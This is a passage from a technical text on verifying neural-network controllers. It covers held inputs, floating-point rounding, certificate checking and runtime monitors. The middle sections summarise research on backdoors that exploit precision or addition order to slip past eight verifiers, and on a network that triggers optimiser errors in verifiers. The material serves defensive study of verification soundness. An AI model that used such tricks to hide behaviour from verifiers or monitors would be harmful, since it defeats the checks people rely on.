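A stronger controller tolerates larger sensor errors but only shorter delays. With u = −10x and a steep enough α, it tolerates an estimation error of up to 0.749. But if the input computed at x = 0.8 is held, the state reaches −0.8 in about 0.2 units of time.

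The margins for different errors add up. Suppose the original controller runs with a model error of 0.1, a sensor error of 0.05 and an update every 0.1 units of time. The first two errors also make the system faster, so q can reach 0.535(e^0.1 − 1) ≈ 0.056. The total is 0.206, which is within the available 0.288.

Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, verify a whole period at once, so they don't need a margin for held inputs. They treat the system as a function from the state at one update to the state at the next, and use alpha-beta-CROWN to prove that this function maps a set into itself. The verifier accepts only boxes as input regions, so they train an invertible network that transforms the state space until a box fits. They found invariant sets for all 45 of their test systems, while a baseline adapted from earlier work found none.

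Such a check covers only the moments when updates occur, so the motion between them needs a separate bound. Most nonlinear systems also have no exact formula for the next state. Numerical integration can approximate it, but the integration error then counts as model error.

Held inputs are also a problem for runtime monitors. CertPM observes a held input's effect on the real system only after it has happened. A lookahead monitor whose region allows for every permitted input covers held inputs too, but that region is larger than one for the actual controller.

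### Exact numbers and computed numbers

Most verifiers bound the output that a network would have in exact arithmetic, while the machine computes a rounded one. Consider a controller with a single ReLU neuron,

π(x) = ReLU(2²⁴ − x) − 2²⁴.

In exact arithmetic this equals −x for every state with |x| ≤ 1, so B(x) = 0.64 − x² proves that the closed loop is safe. But 32-bit floating point has no numbers between 2²⁴ − 1 and 2²⁴, or between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, so for every state from −1 to 0.5 the machine rounds 2²⁴ − x to 2²⁴ and the controller returns zero. A run from x = −0.5 then drifts outwards and enters the unsafe set after about 1.4 units of time. With 64-bit numbers, the same controller is accurate to within a few billionths.

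Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used the same effect to hide backdoors from verifiers. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added neurons that compute sums such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, so the network can behave differently depending on which it runs in. It classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one format and 0.11% in the other.

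Other backdoors depend on the order in which numbers are added, which can change the result because each partial sum is rounded. The order varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once. One network with such a backdoor worked normally when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but misclassified almost everything when it handled one at a time.

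Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on these networks, including β-CROWN, which is part of alpha-beta-CROWN. Every verifier missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of the three order backdoors. The hardest order backdoor never became active in the environments they tested, but a different order of additions would activate it. All the verifiers found the easiest order backdoor.

Interval arithmetic gives sound bounds if the deployed computation is deterministic and the verifier follows its exact precision, rounding and order of operations. For the one-neuron controller at x = −0.8, 32-bit interval arithmetic bounds the control input between 0 and 2. The derivative condition requires at least 0.512 at that point, so the verifier would not accept the certificate.

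An offline proof treats B as a mathematical function that the running system never has to evaluate, so only rounding in the controller matters. If the computed input differs from π(x) by at most ρ, the required margin is ‖∇B(x)g(x)‖·ρ. A runtime monitor has to evaluate B, so rounding also affects its finite differences. Evaluating B also exposes the monitor to a backdoor in the certificate network, which could make B look positive everywhere.

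### Bounding the rounding error

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, bounds the difference between exact and computed outputs for image classifiers. To prove that no small change to an image alters its class, the certifier compares the winning class's lead with a Lipschitz constant times the size of the change.

An earlier certifier of this kind was formally verified and used exact arithmetic, but Murray found that it issued false certificates because the classifiers run in 32-bit arithmetic. For normally trained networks, false certificates appeared only for image changes of about two millionths or less, and a search at the usual sizes of change found none. Adding a million to every neuron of the last hidden layer, then subtracting the effect, made rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered digit classifier still had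 98.33% accuracy, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For a classifier of colour photographs, the figure was 370, or 7.9%.

Murray's remedy bounds the rounding error layer by layer. Each layer scales the error it receives by at most the norm of its weights and adds new rounding error. The certifier then requires the winning class to lead by enough to cover the resulting error as well. The bound holds for any order of additions within a layer's sums, so it also covers the variation that the order-based backdoors exploit.

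For digits, the share of certified images fell only slightly, from 95.7% to 95.5%. For colour photographs it fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, though measurements of a 64-bit execution before deployment raised it to 33.0%. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified no images.

The same layer-by-layer calculation could supply ρ for a ReLU controller, at least if its output layer is linear. It doesn't yet cover tanh networks, because computing tanh involves rounding that the theory leaves out.

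Another approach is to verify the program that actually runs, which fixes the precision and the order of operations. Existing tools can't do this at a useful scale. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general-purpose verifiers for C code on 912 programs that implement networks or parts of them. On 296 properties of small controllers for tasks such as balancing a pole or docking a spacecraft, one tool solved 80 and the other seven solved none.

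### Errors in the verifier

The benchmark by Manino and colleagues also reveals wrong verdicts, because they know most of the correct answers in advance. For example, they tested some functions on every possible 32-bit input and built other networks from logical formulas they knew to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable. CBMC, the tool with the most correct verdicts, gave 371 correct and 121 wrong ones. In every wrong verdict, it reported an error in a correct program, which wastes effort but doesn't violate soundness. Another tool, PeSCo, declared ten faulty programs safe.

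A third tool, ESBMC, gave 295 wrong verdicts in its 2023 version because one algorithm was implemented incorrectly. Its developers discovered the fault only after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark. The 2024 version gave no wrong verdicts, the 2025 version gave ten and the 2026 version gave none, so a good result for one release doesn't guarantee a good result for the next.

Verifiers made for neural networks have had errors too. RPM, for example, gave incorrect results in the comparison with Hyperlyve. Szász and colleagues also tried a backdoor network from 2021 that triggers numerical errors in a verifier's optimiser. It still caused wrong results in three verifiers that rely on such optimisers, including MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming.

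A verifier's answer is more trustworthy if it comes with a proof that a small, separate program can check. For the two-neuron network in the section on offline proof, the verifier had to search for a place to split the interval and for the slope of a line below the ReLU. The proof only has to record the results, a split at x = 0 and a slope of ⅔. The checker then uses exact fractions to confirm that the two halves cover the interval, the line is a valid lower bound on the ReLU, and the resulting bounds on the network are positive. The checker doesn't search, so a bug in the verifier's search can't make it accept a false claim. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added similar proofs to Marabou in 2022.

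The verifier has to record every box it cleared, and for a system like the Cart-Pole benchmark, with three million regions examined, the record could be very long. A lookahead monitor would also have to finish the checking within its time limit at every step.

A separate checker helps only if it is simpler than the verifier. Manino and colleagues point out that the software verification competition checks proofs with an ensemble of other verifiers, which may themselves be wrong. Murray used the proof assistant Rocq to check the theory, but the certifier that runs is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Even a fully verified program is guaranteed only to meet its specification, as the false certificates from the exact-arithmetic certifier show.

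### What observed data can reveal

A runtime monitor uses the same sensors and usually the same kind of processor as the controller, and a lookahead monitor also uses a model and a verifier. Adding a monitor therefore removes none of these sources of error, but its records can help engineers find them.

Suppose that a monitor observes a failure of the derivative condition at a state where an offline proof rules one out. Recomputing the condition there from the model, in exact arithmetic, tests the verifier. If the condition fails in the model too, the verifier accepted a false certificate. If it holds, the cause must be somewhere else:

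- Recomputing the controller's recorded outputs at higher precision exposes rounding errors and most precision backdoors.
- The recorded update times show whether any input was held for too long.
- Comparing each observed change of state with the change that the model predicts for the recorded input exposes model error.

With observations every 0.1 units of time and measurement errors of up to 0.001, the last comparison is accurate to about 0.02, so a constant push of 0.3 would be obvious. A discrepancy that exceeds ε by more than measurement error can explain disproves the assumed bound. The betting monitors described earlier can detect smaller changes statistically if they persist. Discrepancies below ε don't prove that the bound holds in states the system hasn't visited, or that it will still hold if the wind gets stronger.

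A constant sensor error is much harder to find. If the sensor in the running example reads 0.1 too low, the controller brings the reading to about 0.001 while the true state settles at 0.101. The model predicts that the reading should then fall at a rate of 0.001, but the observed rate is zero. This difference is far too small to notice, so the monitor's data show a run that converges to the target as it should. At a reading of 0.5 the difference is 0.091, which the monitor could detect but could not distinguish from a model error. Telling the two apart requires a second, independent sensor.
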